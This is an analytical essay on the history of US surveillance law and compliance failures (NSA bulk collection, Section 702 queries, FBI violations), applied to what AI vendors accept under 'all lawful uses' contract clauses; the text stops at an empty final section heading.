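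Until recently, cost limited surveillance more than law did. No agency could afford to have people read every text message from a month to find critics of the government, and a keyword search misses anyone who avoids the keywords. A language model can read all of the messages for meaning. In the studies that Just Security describes, language models matched pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles and accurately inferred people's politics from writing that never mentioned their politics. An analyst can therefore ask for everyone in a dataset who has a given trait, such as being likely to attend a protest against immigration raids. Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that language models also erode the rules meant to protect Americans in foreign intelligence work.

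The executive branch's safeguards leave most decisions to the agencies. A 2024 framework calls for extra care with "sensitive" commercial data, but each agency decides whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' information. On 5 June 2026 the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's rules on AI in national security. The replacement memorandum requires national security uses of AI to respect the Constitution and privacy law but doesn't explain how agencies should carry this out, so in effect the government has applied the "all lawful uses" standard to itself.

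Scott, who directs EPIC's work on surveillance oversight, quotes a New York Times report that the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow analysis of Americans' bulk location and web browsing data. The report supports thezvi's account of why the talks failed. OpenAI reportedly excludes intelligence work, but this may not stop such analysis because, as Nolan points out, the Defense Intelligence Agency does some of its work under the laws that govern the military.

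### Warrantless wiretapping, 2001 to 2007

The disputes over purchases concern gaps in the law, but after the attacks of September 2001 the government went further and interpreted the law in a way that set FISA aside. On 4 October, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept calls and emails between the United States and other countries without court orders when it suspected a terrorist link. FISA required court orders for such wiretaps and made it a crime to conduct them without statutory authority. The NSA also collected Americans' phone and internet records in bulk.

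A month after the program began, John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel, wrote a legal opinion justifying it. He argued that Congress could not constitutionally limit the president's power, as commander in chief, to gather intelligence on an enemy in wartime. Nobody else in his office knew about the program, and the White House did not let the NSA's lawyers read the opinion. Attorney General John Ashcroft certified that the program was legal when it came up for renewal, roughly every six weeks.

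In late 2003 the office's new head, Jack Goldsmith, and his colleague Patrick Philbin reviewed Yoo's work. They found that Yoo had described parts of the program inaccurately and ignored a section of FISA that allows only 15 days of warrantless surveillance after Congress declares war. They could find no adequate legal basis for collecting internet records in bulk. In March 2004, while Ashcroft was in the hospital, his deputy James Comey refused to certify the program. Two senior White House officials went to Ashcroft's bedside for a signature, and he also refused.

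Bush renewed the program the next day anyway, with his White House counsel signing in place of the attorney general. Comey, FBI director Robert Mueller and other officials prepared to resign. According to Astral Codex Ten, some officials threatened to leave without knowing what the program was, because they assumed it must be bad. Bush gave way and suspended the bulk collection of internet records.

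The revolt changed the legal justification for the surveillance more than the surveillance itself. In May 2004 Goldsmith wrote a new opinion arguing that Congress had permitted the wiretaps when it authorized force against al-Qaeda in 2001. In July the FISA Court secretly approved bulk collection of internet records under a law on devices that log dialed numbers, and the NSA resumed it. The New York Times exposed the wiretapping in December 2005, but it continued without court orders until the FISA Court approved a version of it in January 2007. Congress then passed a temporary law and, in 2008, Section 702. A federal judge in Detroit had ruled the program illegal in 2006, but an appeals court threw out the case because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had intercepted their communications. The presidential program ran for more than five years, and no appeals court decided whether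 it was legal. Phone companies that had helped faced dozens of lawsuits.

### Bulk phone records, 2006 to 2015

Section 215 of the Patriot Act allowed the FBI to obtain business records that were "relevant" to an authorized terrorism investigation. In May 2006 the government persuaded the FISA Court that records of nearly all Americans' phone calls met this test. The records showed the numbers at each end of a call and its timing. The government argued that all of them were relevant because investigators could not know in advance which ones would connect a terrorist to his contacts. The NSA had been gathering phone records on the president's authority since 2001, and it now had a court order for them.

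More than a dozen judges renewed the order, about every 90 days, although the NSA repeatedly broke its conditions. None of them wrote an opinion explaining how Section 215 allowed bulk collection until August 2013, less than three months after Snowden's leak, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. For seven years, the public had no way of knowing that "relevant" had been interpreted to allow bulk collection.

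In May 2015 the Second Circuit ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Section 215 did not authorize the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. The judges found that the government had stretched "relevant" beyond its ordinary meaning to cover records that might be useful in some future inquiry. The government also argued that Congress had endorsed this reading when it renewed Section 215. The court rejected that argument because the public and many members of Congress did not know about the interpretation.

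Within a month Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection after a six-month transition. A FISA Court judge allowed the program to resume during the transition, writing that the Second Circuit's rulings did not bind his court and that he disagreed with its analysis. The NSA stopped in November 2015, nine and a half years after the first court order.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, also found the program unlawful in *United States v. Moalin* (2020), and suspected that it had violated the Constitution too. The program had ended almost five years earlier. The court still upheld the convictions of Basaaly Moalin and three others for sending money to the Somali group al-Shabaab, because it found that the phone records had not tainted the trial evidence.

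### Searching for an American: *Hasbajrami*

Under the government's interpretation of the law, which is still in force, officials need no warrant to search messages lawfully collected under Section 702 for information about an American. Government lawyers argue that the Fourth Amendment applied when the agency collected the messages, and that looking through messages it already holds is not another search. The FISA Court approved the government's querying procedures again in 2024.

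The prosecution of Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident of the United States, tested this reading. Agents arrested him in September 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received a 15-year sentence. The government revealed only afterward that some of its evidence derived from warrantless Section 702 collection. The trial judge let him withdraw his plea but refused to exclude the evidence, and he pleaded guilty again while keeping his right to appeal.

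In 2019 the Second Circuit upheld incidental collection but treated each query as a separate event that must itself be reasonable. As *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains, the court reasoned that having information does not always entitle officials to look through it. For example, they need a warrant to search a phone they have lawfully seized. The judges also worried that a vast store of messages, open to domestic law enforcement, would begin to resemble a dragnet. They sent the case back to the trial court because the record contained too little about the searches.

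In a ruling made public in early 2025, the trial court held that searching Section 702 data for an American presumptively requires a warrant. The foreign intelligence exception applies only if the government shows that getting a warrant would have hindered its work. Agents had searched for Hasbajrami over many months with no emergency, and the court found it "simply inconceivable" that a warrant would have hindered them. The court still ruled against him because the agents had followed court-approved procedures in 2011. It applied the good-faith exception, which allows evidence when officials reasonably believed they were obeying the law.

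Critics of the ruling argue on Lawfare, a national security law site, that a query only helps analysts find what the government already has. The intelligence agencies add that they often search the data for an American at the start of an inquiry, before they could show probable cause. Other commentators say the exception is too generous, since the government could usually think of a reason why a warrant would slow it down. The Second Circuit heard the second appeal on 28 April 2026, according to the ACLU (2026), and does not seem to have ruled yet.

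The outcome matters for AI because a model that turns intercepted messages into profiles of sixty Americans does roughly the work of sixty queries. If each query is a separate search, the analyst might need sixty warrants, unless the exception applied, whereas the analyst needs none if the government is right. Even if Hasbajrami wins, the ruling would not bind the FISA Court, which could keep approving warrantless queries while judges in New York excluded the resulting evidence from trials.

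### Did legal review correct these programs?

Defenders of the system can point out that lawyers reviewed all of these programs, that federal judges approved much of the surveillance, and that Congress rewrote the law after the worst failures. Klein (2026), a former chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in January that nobody had documented an intentional abuse of Section 702 in nearly two decades. He described the breaches as unintentional and noted that Congress had enacted dozens of reforms in 2024. The three cases above are a biased sample, since each led to a serious legal defeat or revolt. Courts have accepted other contested readings of the law, including the one on incidental collection, and nobody outside the government knows how many secret opinions would fail in open court.

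Legal review did work in 2004, when government lawyers rejected a bad opinion and forced a president to back down. But this happened only because a new official got to see the opinion, two years after Yoo wrote it. The phone-records program ended after nine years, following a leak, and Hasbajrami learned of the warrantless collection only after his sentencing. Klein's point about intent doesn't help much here either. NSA staff who worked on the phone records had a court order authorizing the program, so a program can run unlawfully for years without anyone intending an abuse.

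Little in the events of 2026 suggests that correction has become faster. In June, Wyden (2026) told senators that the FISA Court's opinion of 17 March, still secret, describes serious abuses of Section 702. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Cotton and Warner, had asked the administration to publish it by 15 May, but the administration refused. Both men support the program, so their request is better evidence that the opinion matters than Wyden's description of it. Wyden had warned in an earlier letter that the government was considering an appeal instead of fixing the problems. In October, Laperruque (2026) accused the government of breaking the law by continuing to withhold the opinion in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*

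Wyden also told the Senate in April that several administrations have relied on a secret interpretation of Section 702 that affects Americans' privacy (Congressional Record, 2026). He cannot reveal the interpretation, so nobody without a clearance can judge whether he is right. But he was right in 2013 about the phone records program, which also rested on a secret interpretation of a public statute.

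Section 702 came with an expiry date. Goitein (2026), a Brennan Center lawyer, notes in her testimony that few surveillance powers do. Executive Order 12333 has none, and neither does the agencies' view that they may buy data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, so no scheduled vote forces Congress to revisit either one.

### What a vendor agrees to

A vendor that allows all lawful uses has, in practice, agreed to follow the government's current legal opinion. Suppose an AI company had sold the NSA a model in 2008 to find patterns in phone records, under an "all lawful uses" clause. If the company had questioned the work's legality, the agency could have shown a cleared employee a current order from a federal judge. The company would have had little ground to refuse, and refusing might have breached the contract. In 2015, an appeals court ruled that the statute the government relied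 on had never authorized the phone records program.

The company could then argue that the NSA had broken the clause all along, because "lawful" ordinarily refers to what the law is, not what one party believed it was. The argument might help in a dispute over past use, but it would have come seven years too late to stop the analysis. Goldsmith could challenge the 2001 opinion because he had read it and knew how the program worked. A vendor usually won't see the legal opinion or know how the program works unless its contract provides for both.

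A contract term that prohibited analyzing Americans' phone records in bulk would have applied in 2008 whatever the FISA Court had approved. The NSA might have disputed what "bulk" meant, but the company could have read the term and known that the work was prohibited without seeing a secret court opinion.

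## Did the NSA keep to its court orders?

In 2008, the NSA could have shown an AI company its court order for phone records. That order also limited how analysts searched the records, and the NSA was breaking those limits every day. The judges who kept renewing the order didn't know. The government admitted the violations in January 2009 and disclosed four more large failures in FISA Court-supervised surveillance over the next nine years. The court's opinions on the earlier failures, which the government began declassifying in 2013, describe them in detail, but many of the numbers are redacted.

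### The phone-records alert list

The court let the NSA search the phone records only with numbers it had reasonable grounds to link to particular terrorist groups. This condition was central to the court's approval. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that he would ordinarily have had grounds to refuse an application covering so many people who were not under suspicion.

The NSA also kept an "alert list" of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Every day it compared the list with new records and notified analysts of any match. In January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had the required approval, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), which Walton issued on 2 March. The NSA allowed further analysis only with approved numbers, which limited the harm. But the daily comparison was itself a search that the court had prohibited, and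 the NSA had done it since the program began in May 2006.

The NSA said some staff thought the restriction applied only to "archived" data, meaning records already stored in certain databases. Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity" because it would have let the NSA avoid the rule by choosing when to archive a record. The agency's lawyers had approved the procedure, and the NSA pointed out that it resembled procedures for its other collection. Walton thought this resemblance suggested a worse problem, that the agency had treated court-supervised records like data the court's rules didn't cover.

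The NSA had also misdescribed the list to the court. In August 2006 it reported that every foreign number on the list had met the suspicion standard, and it made similar statements until December 2008. The lawyer who drafted the report had asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected the error. The NSA later concluded that the people who reviewed the draft had understood its terms differently, and that no single person had understood the whole system.

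Analysts also broke the rule in manual searches. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched with 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers without realizing they were searching the phone-records database. The NSA retrained them and changed the software so that analysts had to deliberately turn on access to the database. Two analysts still searched with 280 unapproved numbers between December 2008 and January 2009.

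In January, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) raised the possibility of contempt proceedings or a referral to investigators, and asked who in the executive branch knew about the alert list. In February, the U.S. government (2009) conceded that its descriptions were inaccurate and that the order permitting the collection had not authorized the list, but asked the court to leave that order in place. Walton's March order punished nobody. He concluded that the rules protecting Americans' records had "never functioned effectively", but let the collection continue because the government insisted it was vital. Until the NSA regained his confidence, he required it to get the court's approval for each search, except to prevent an imminent threat to life.

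More breaches came out while these restrictions were in force. The NSA told the Justice Department on 30 April that analysts were still searching and storing the records in ways the court had forbidden, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a University of Michigan archive of court cases. In June the NSA disclosed that it had put search results into a database open to other agencies. Normal searching resumed that autumn. Homan (2014), who summarized the later orders for the archive, notes that on 30 October the court let authorized analysts share results with trained colleagues.

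### Five years of excess internet data

In 2004, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved an NSA program to collect internet metadata, which is information about messages, such as email addresses, without their contents. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly allowed the NSA to collect only specified categories of metadata. Judge John Bates later reviewed how the program had operated in the court's *Memorandum Opinion*. The opinion's date is blacked out, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *FISA Docket PR-TT ---- (Bates, J.) (July 2010)* places it in July 2010.

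The government admitted to collecting too much data during the program's first authorization. It blamed poor management and a lack of internal checks, and denied any bad faith. The Deputy Secretary of Defense also passed on the NSA director's assurance that the agency had never collected any category of data the court had not approved, but Bates found that it had.

After that first disclosure, NSA lawyers had to inspect samples of the data at least twice in each 90-day period. In August 2009 the agency also finished a full review of the program, which the phone-records failures had prompted. The government assured the court that its technology collected only authorized data. NSA lawyers then discovered that "virtually every" record the program had produced contained some data outside the approved categories. This had gone on since 2004, and neither the full review nor about five years of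 inspections had caught it.

The government said staff had not translated the technical details accurately for the court, but nobody gave Bates a full explanation. He wrote that the "most charitable interpretation possible" was that the poor management behind the first breach had never improved and that the officials responsible for oversight had failed.

The NSA also broke a separate rule on sharing information about U.S. persons with other agencies. A designated senior official first had to decide that the information related to counterterrorism and that the recipient needed it. Bates found no record that anyone at the NSA had made this decision before Walton began requiring weekly reports, and he wrote that the agency had "simply ignored" the requirement. In one period, about 47 analysts from the FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center used a shared database containing unfiltered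 results.

The program lapsed after the discovery. In 2010 the government asked to restart it on a larger scale and to use all the data it had already collected, including the unauthorized data. Bates allowed the restart with conditions, but he only partly granted the request to use the old data, because FISA makes it a crime to use information from surveillance that one knows, or has reason to know, was unauthorized. He let the NSA use the rest of the unauthorized data, "albeit reluctantly", after senior officials personally promised to watch the program closely. The NSA ended the program in 2011, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *FISA Docket PR-TT ---- (Walton, J.) (February 2009)*.

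### Tens of thousands of domestic messages

Under Section 702, the NSA collected internet messages mostly from service providers, but it also intercepted some on the internet's main cables, a method called upstream collection. The statute required targeting procedures reasonably designed to prevent the NSA from intentionally collecting any message it knew at the time to be wholly domestic, meaning that the sender and all intended recipients were in the United States.

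On 2 May 2011 the government told the FISA Court that upstream equipment captured whole "transactions", which could contain one message or many. If a target's email address appeared anywhere in a transaction, the NSA took all of it. For example, if a webmail page showed twenty messages and one of them mentioned the target's address, the NSA could collect all twenty. The NSA had been collecting transactions since before the court first approved Section 702 surveillance in 2008, so judges had approved the program for about three years without knowing that it collected whole transactions.

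A wholly domestic message could end up in the database as part of such a bundle or on its own. If the sister in Ohio sent a friend in Texas her brother's email address, and the message passed through a foreign server or an international link that the NSA was monitoring, the NSA would collect it. This was "about" collection, which captured messages that merely mentioned a target.

Until the summer of 2011, the government maintained that the NSA had never found a wholly domestic message in its upstream data. When Bates pressed for details, NSA analysts manually reviewed a random sample of 50,440 of the 13.25 million transactions the agency had collected in the first half of that year. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2011), which Bates issued in October, gives the estimates based on that sample.

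| | Transactions with several messages | Transactions with one message |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the sample | 5,081 | about 45,400 |
| Wholly domestic messages found | in 10 transactions; 224 more unclear | not counted |
| Rate used | 0.197% | 0.197%, as a ceiling |
| Estimate for six months | 996 to 4,965 | up to about 23,000 |
| Estimate for a year | about 2,000 to 10,000 | up to about 46,000 |

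The estimate for bundles is a range because it rests on only ten cases. The NSA put its statistical confidence at 95 percent, according to a U.S. government letter to the court (2011). It never counted the domestic messages among single-message transactions, and told the court only that such messages should be no more common there than in the bundles. Bates therefore used the bundles' rate as an upper limit for the single messages.

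The Japan Times (2013) reported a total of up to 56,000 domestic messages a year, which is the sum of the two highest figures. The evidence supports nothing more exact than Bates's own phrase, "tens of thousands". He calculated one of the two figures, 46,000, from the exact rate in the sample, and using the top of the statistical range would have given almost 90,000. The true number could also have been far lower, since nobody measured it.

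The government argued that it had collected these messages unintentionally. Bates rejected this because the equipment was working as designed and the NSA now knew what it would capture. He still approved the targeting procedures, because the statute's ban covered only messages that the agency knew to be domestic at the moment of collection, and its equipment could not identify them. He wrote that the NSA had "circumvented the spirit" of the law. OpenAI's agreement bars "intentionally" using its system for domestic surveillance, but similar wording in Section 702 did not stop the NSA from knowingly collecting tens of thousands of Americans' private messages a year.

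Bates ruled that the NSA's plan for handling the messages after collecting them violated both FISA's minimization requirement and the Fourth Amendment. The agency had proposed to keep most bundles for at least five years without marking them, even after an analyst had noticed an unrelated American's messages inside. A government representative had conceded at a hearing that marking the bundles would be better, but nobody had yet checked whether it was feasible.

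The government stressed that domestic messages made up a tiny share of the more than 26 million transactions collected each year. Bates agreed that the share was small, but considered tens of thousands of protected messages a very large number in itself. He also complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about the scope of a major program. The government submitted revised procedures, and upstream collection continued.

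### The audit that leaked in 2013

These cases were unusually large. An internal audit from May 2012, which Edward Snowden gave to the Washington Post, covers the routine ones. The NSA counted 2,776 incidents in the previous 12 months in which it collected, stored, accessed or shared protected communications without authority. (The ACLU's page for the document gives 2,766, probably by mistake, since the news reports agree on 2,776.) Most were unintended, and they ranged from typing errors to serious violations of law (Gellman 2013, *NSA broke privacy rules thousands of times per year, audit finds*).

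The number of incidents is a poor guide to how many people they affected. One of the most serious involved the unauthorized use of data about more than 3,000 Americans and green-card holders, according to MaltaToday's *NSA broke privacy rules, leaked audit finds*. Many others involved "roamers", foreign phones that the NSA was lawfully tracking until their owners carried them into the United States. The Associated Press report *NSA spying broke privacy rules many times (Update)* (2013) describes a jump in such cases in early 2012, which the auditors thought might be due to Chinese targets visiting relatives for the lunar new year. The NSA can hardly avoid some errors of this kind, since it may not know that a phone has entered the country until it has intercepted a call.

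Gawker's *The NSA Broke Privacy Rules Thousands of Times. Per Year* quotes an NSA official who told the Post that the number of incidents "looks a little different" when compared with the agency's total activity. That is a fair point about the rate, but a weaker answer to the incidents that involved court orders, where a single mistake could affect thousands of people.

### Prohibited searches and the end of "about" collection

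After 2011, the NSA's rules prohibited analysts from searching upstream data with U.S. persons' identifiers, such as email addresses. The ban was meant to protect people like the Texas friend, whose messages might be in the data by accident. On 24 October 2016, two days before the court's deadline for ruling on the government's annual submission, officials told the court orally that analysts had been running these searches more often than the government had previously disclosed. The NSA's inspector general and compliance office had found the problem, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017), by Judge Rosemary Collyer.

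The inspector general had looked at searches for U.S. persons who were already surveillance targets under other sections of FISA. These searches broke the rule, but they are less troubling than searches for people with no court order against them. Lawfare quotes the finding that the problem was "widespread at all periods of review". The court blacked out the number of analysts and searches involved, so the public cannot judge the scale.

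At a hearing on 26 October the court accused the government of an institutional "lack of candor" and described the matter as a serious Fourth Amendment issue. The NSA had known about the prohibited searches for about ten months before it told the court, according to emptywheel's *NSA's Unsatisfying Response to Rosemary Collyer's "Lack of Candor" Accusations*, a post on a national security blog. When Senator Chuck Grassley later asked about the delay, a senior NSA lawyer replied that the agency had at first found some errors, an answer that did not satisfy the blogger. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Release of the FISC Opinion Approving the 2016 Section 702 Certifications* calls the searches inadvertent.

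Collyer postponed her ruling twice, the first time until 31 January 2017. As that date approached, she was not convinced that the government had established the extent of the problem or found a way to fix it. On 30 March the government proposed instead that the NSA stop "about" collection and take from the backbone only messages to or from a target. Collyer approved the new rules on 26 April.

This went further than the earlier remedies, which relied on training, software and closer supervision. Once the NSA stopped collecting messages that mentioned a target but were not to or from one, an analyst who broke the search rule could no longer find such messages in newly collected data. The NSA gave up some intelligence to do this, while the court was withholding approval for the following year's program.

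### The call records deleted in 2018

After Congress ended bulk collection in 2015, phone companies kept the call records and the NSA obtained some of them through a court-approved process. On 28 June 2018, the NSA (2018) announced that it had begun deleting every call record it had acquired this way since 2015. Several months earlier, analysts had noticed "technical irregularities" in data from the companies, which included records that the NSA had no authority to receive. The agency could not separate those records from the rest, so it started deleting all of them on 23 May.

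The statement gave no total, but Firstpost put it at more than 685 million call records. Nobody has published the number of unauthorized records or a court opinion on the episode, so the NSA's account of the cause is hard to check. EFF (2018), a digital rights group, saw a pattern of the agency blaming technical problems that it claims are beyond its control.

The group's complaint is partly justified. The errors this time apparently began in the companies' data, and the NSA deleted the records, whereas in 2010 it had tried to keep the internet metadata. But the agency had again run a program for years before noticing that it was receiving data the law did not allow, and Congress had designed this program to limit what the NSA received.

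### Error, misunderstanding or abuse?

The roaming phones and the faulty call records look like technical errors. So does a case Walton cited in 2009, in which a filter meant to block excess collection had not worked since an NSA site opened the previous July. Walton refused to accept new software as proof that a problem was solved. An AI vendor that offers filters to prevent misuse would face the same objection and have to show that they work in the agency's own systems.

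The alert list, the sharing rule and the 2011 bundles are harder to explain as technical errors. The systems worked as people had set them up, but those people had misread the rules, forgotten them, or failed to describe their work accurately to the court. Some of these explanations are generous. The declassified opinions don't establish whether the lawyers who approved a reading that "strains credulity" were careless or preferred an answer that let the program continue.

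None of the judges found that NSA staff had searched these databases for personal or political purposes. In 2011, Bates referred to the "good-faith mistakes and omissions" that the government reported every year. The government itself brought all five failures to light, and an agency intent on abuse would have had little reason to tell a judge about the alert list. A spokeswoman told reporters in 2013 that the NSA reports its mistakes to federal overseers and investigates them, according to the Associated Press. The agency also sends regular reports to the Intelligence Oversight Board, a White House body, including one for the first quarter of 2013 (NSA, 2013).

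ExposeFacts' *Institutional Lack of Candor*, a critical account of the violations, points out that the FISA Court has no independent means of checking compliance. The court therefore learns only about breaches that someone in the government has noticed and decided to disclose. Before disclosing the violations in 2009 and 2011, the government had given judges false descriptions of the programs, which they relied on when they renewed them.

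An agency's honest misunderstanding of a court order is also a serious problem for a vendor. If an AI company had asked in 2007 whether the NSA was following its court order on phone records, the agency's lawyers could have sincerely said yes and offered as proof the same inaccurate reports that had satisfied the court.

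## Did the FBI follow the rules for querying Americans' communications?

The NSA's largest failures concerned what it collected and how it described its programs to judges, while the FBI's mostly came later, when its staff searched messages the government already held. The bureau receives Section 702 data on only a small share of targets, 3.67 percent in 2024, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). It may receive messages only from targets relevant to one of its open, full national security investigations. But the FBI also investigates ordinary crimes and vets people, so its staff have many reasons to search a database for an American's name. In the year to November 2021, they ran almost three million queries about U.S. persons.

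### What makes a query compliant

Under procedures that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews each year, a query must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence information. The person running it must have that purpose, know specific facts that make such a result likely, and choose terms that don't retrieve more than necessary. The court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that, to qualify, information about a U.S. person must be necessary to the country's ability to protect itself against threats such as terrorism, while information about a foreigner need only relate to that ability.

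Suppose the FBI is investigating the businessman in Istanbul for buying parts for a foreign weapons program, so it receives his messages. Bank records show that he sent his sister in Ohio $40,000, and an informant says the sister passed it to a supplier. An agent wants to search the database for the sister's email address. The agent writes down these facts, marks the address as belonging to a U.S. person and limits the search to her own case. An FBI attorney approves the query, as the rules have required since April 2024, and the agent runs it. The query follows the rules, even though no judge has reviewed it and the agent may not have probable cause to believe that the sister committed a crime.

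Now suppose the sister applies for a job at an FBI office, and a security officer searches for her name to see whether anything comes up. The query breaks the rules because he knows nothing that connects her to foreign intelligence. It would break them even if it returned her brother's messages, because the standard depends on what he knew before searching.

A typing error can also make a query noncompliant. If the agent misspells the sister's address, she has no facts suggesting that the misspelled address will return foreign intelligence. Compliance statistics therefore count harmless typing errors together with searches that agents should not have run.

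### The 2018 ruling

Audits found no significant problems in the first years of Section 702. From about 2016, the Justice Department lawyers who review FBI queries found a growing number that did not meet the standard, and they attributed many of them to "fundamental misunderstandings". The software also let employees run a long list of search terms at once, in a "batch job", with a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper queries.

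The Intercept (2019) listed several examples from the court's ruling. On 1 December 2017 the FBI ran 6,800 queries using Social Security numbers. A contract linguist searched for himself, other FBI employees and relatives. Over four days in March 2017 the FBI searched for communications related to one of its own facilities, which The Intercept took as a sign that agents were spying on other agents. An encyclopedia article, *FBI Section 702 query violations*, puts the March searches at more than 70,000 and connects them to security reviews of people who needed access to FBI buildings. Vetting seems the more likely explanation, but the standard still forbids vetting searches that aren't based on specific facts.

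The Intercept also reported that the FBI ran about 3.1 million searches related to U.S. persons in 2017, compared with 7,500 by the CIA and NSA combined. The FBI's figure probably includes many searches for foreigners, because the bureau did not record which search terms belonged to Americans at the time.

One of two violations that Judge James Boasberg found in October 2018 concerned the FBI's query records. Congress had told the agencies to record each U.S.-person query term, but the FBI kept all its queries together without marking which ones concerned Americans. The government argued that staff would have to research people's nationality before searching, which would slow investigations and discourage useful queries. Boasberg replied that the court could not put policy concerns ahead of the statute, according to *Summary* (Benger, Chertoff and colleagues, 2019).

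Boasberg also found that the FBI had applied the query standard so badly that its procedures in practice violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment, although he accepted the standard's wording. He wanted staff to write down, before reading the results, why they expected a query about an American to meet the standard. An appeals court upheld his ruling on records in 2019 without deciding whether the law also required written reasons. The FBI then changed its systems to ask for them.

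### More than 278,000 improper queries

The 2019 changes had two weaknesses. Staff could pick a reason for a search from a menu of common ones, which required little thought. The FBI's search software also still included Section 702 data unless the user excluded it, a default meant to keep staff from missing a threat. Many employees searched Americans' messages without knowing it.

In 2020 and 2021 the Justice Department reported more violations to the court. FBI staff had run a batch job on people arrested during the civil unrest of summer 2020, and had searched for people suspected of involvement in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Other batch jobs covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Staff had also searched for members of Congress. According to the inspector general, in each case they lacked specific facts suggesting that the search would find foreign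 intelligence or evidence of a crime.

The public learned the scale of the violations in May 2023, when the government released a Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court opinion issued on 21 April 2022. News reports on the opinion gave a total of more than 278,000 improper queries. Some reports placed the queries in 2020 and early 2021 and others spread them over several years, so the total should not be compared with the number of queries in any single year. It counts searches, not people, and includes only the violations that reviewers found.

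The improper queries in the figure failed a looser standard than today's. Until April 2024, FBI staff could also search Section 702 data for evidence of ordinary crimes, so a query about a suspected fraudster could comply if the agent had good reason to expect such evidence.

The court had called the FBI's problems "substantial and persistent" in September 2021 and the bureau's reading of the standard "unreasonably lenient". But in its April 2022 opinion, after the FBI had made further changes, the court approved the bureau's procedures, both as written and as the bureau was likely to carry them out.

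### The court-order rule for criminal cases

In 2018 Congress also created a narrow warrant requirement. The FBI needed a FISA Court order to read messages returned by a U.S.-person query if the query was not designed to find foreign intelligence and was connected to an established criminal investigation unrelated to national security. Agents did not need an order if the messages could help prevent a threat to life or if the FBI was deciding whether to open a national security investigation.

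As of September 2021, the FBI had never asked for such an order, although the Justice Department had reported multiple violations of the rule. The department also told the court that over three months the FBI had run no U.S.-person queries solely for evidence of a crime. The court said this "strains credulity", a phrase Judge Walton had used about the NSA's alert list in 2009.

The court order requirement applied only if the agent's purpose was purely criminal, and agents stated their own purpose. An agent who described a search as seeking foreign intelligence didn't need one, which probably explains part of this record.

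In April 2024 the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act replaced the earlier rule with a ban on searches made only to find evidence of a crime, with exceptions for threats to life and for the duty to preserve or hand over evidence in litigation. The FBI's software now blocks a query if an employee selects a crime-only purpose, and technical staff run any that fall under an exception. From September to November 2024, the FBI ran 348 crime-only queries, and staff read the contents returned by 62 of them.

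### Why the number of queries fell

In the summer of 2021 the FBI changed its software to search Section 702 data only if the user chose to include it. Lawyers also had to approve any batch job of 100 or more queries. That autumn, the FBI began requiring staff to type their reasons for a query instead of choosing them from a menu. From March 2022, the deputy director had to approve searches for politicians, journalists and certain other people. In September 2023 the FBI began requiring a reason before the search ran, because some users had found ways to read the results without entering one.

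The 2024 act wrote many of these rules into law. It also required a supervisor or attorney to approve each U.S.-person query, except in emergencies, and required the Justice Department to audit all such queries within 180 days. The table combines the inspector general's figures with the 2025 total from a government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026).

| Year to November | FBI queries about U.S. persons | Main changes during the year |
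|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | none |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Section 702 data excluded by default; typed reasons; lawyers approve large batch jobs |
| 2022 | 119,383 | deputy director approves the most sensitive searches |
| 2023 | 57,094 | penalties for repeated negligence; lawyers approve all batch jobs |
| 2024 | 5,518 | prior approval and audit of every query |
| 2025 | 7,413 | software records searches made with a filter |

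The 2021 peak came mostly from batch jobs in one investigation of foreign hackers trying to break into American infrastructure. The drop that followed seems to have had more to do with a software change than with restraint. The court compared the three months before and after the default search setting changed and found no other apparent explanation. Many of the earlier queries were therefore accidental, run by people looking for something else in the FBI's files.

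The later decline is harder to explain, and nobody has studied it properly. FBI witnesses told the inspector general that colleagues disliked the paperwork and audits and feared punishment for honest mistakes. Some called the suspension of access "FISA jail". Several FBI and Justice Department officials worried that staff had stopped running necessary searches and could miss a threat. Supporters of lighter rules can reasonably cite this as a drawback, though none of the witnesses who ran queries said they were reluctant themselves.

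The number of FBI queries of Americans' data under Section 702 rose by about a third in 2025, according to an FBI letter to Congress described in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). In its fact sheet, the government classifies 3,934 of that year's queries as searches for targets or subjects and 786 as searches for victims, leaving about 2,700 unexplained.

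Wyden is more worried about who the searches concerned. He told senators in June that searches in the category covering politicians, activists and journalists had more than tripled in 2025, and that the FBI refused to explain why. The increase doesn't show that agents searched for Trump's critics, because the category also includes a catch-all for delicate matters. Some of the 1,075 queries that staff labeled sensitive during the inspector general's review fell only under that catch-all. Without an explanation from the FBI, outsiders can't tell whether the increase came from an unusual run of counterintelligence cases or from political spying.

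The 2024 act bars political appointees from approving such searches, but the ban is weaker than it seems. Dan Bongino was not a career FBI employee when he became deputy director in March 2025, yet the bureau appointed him through its career process and did not count him as a political appointee. He declined the inspector general's request for an interview.

### The inspector general's report and the 98.9 percent figure

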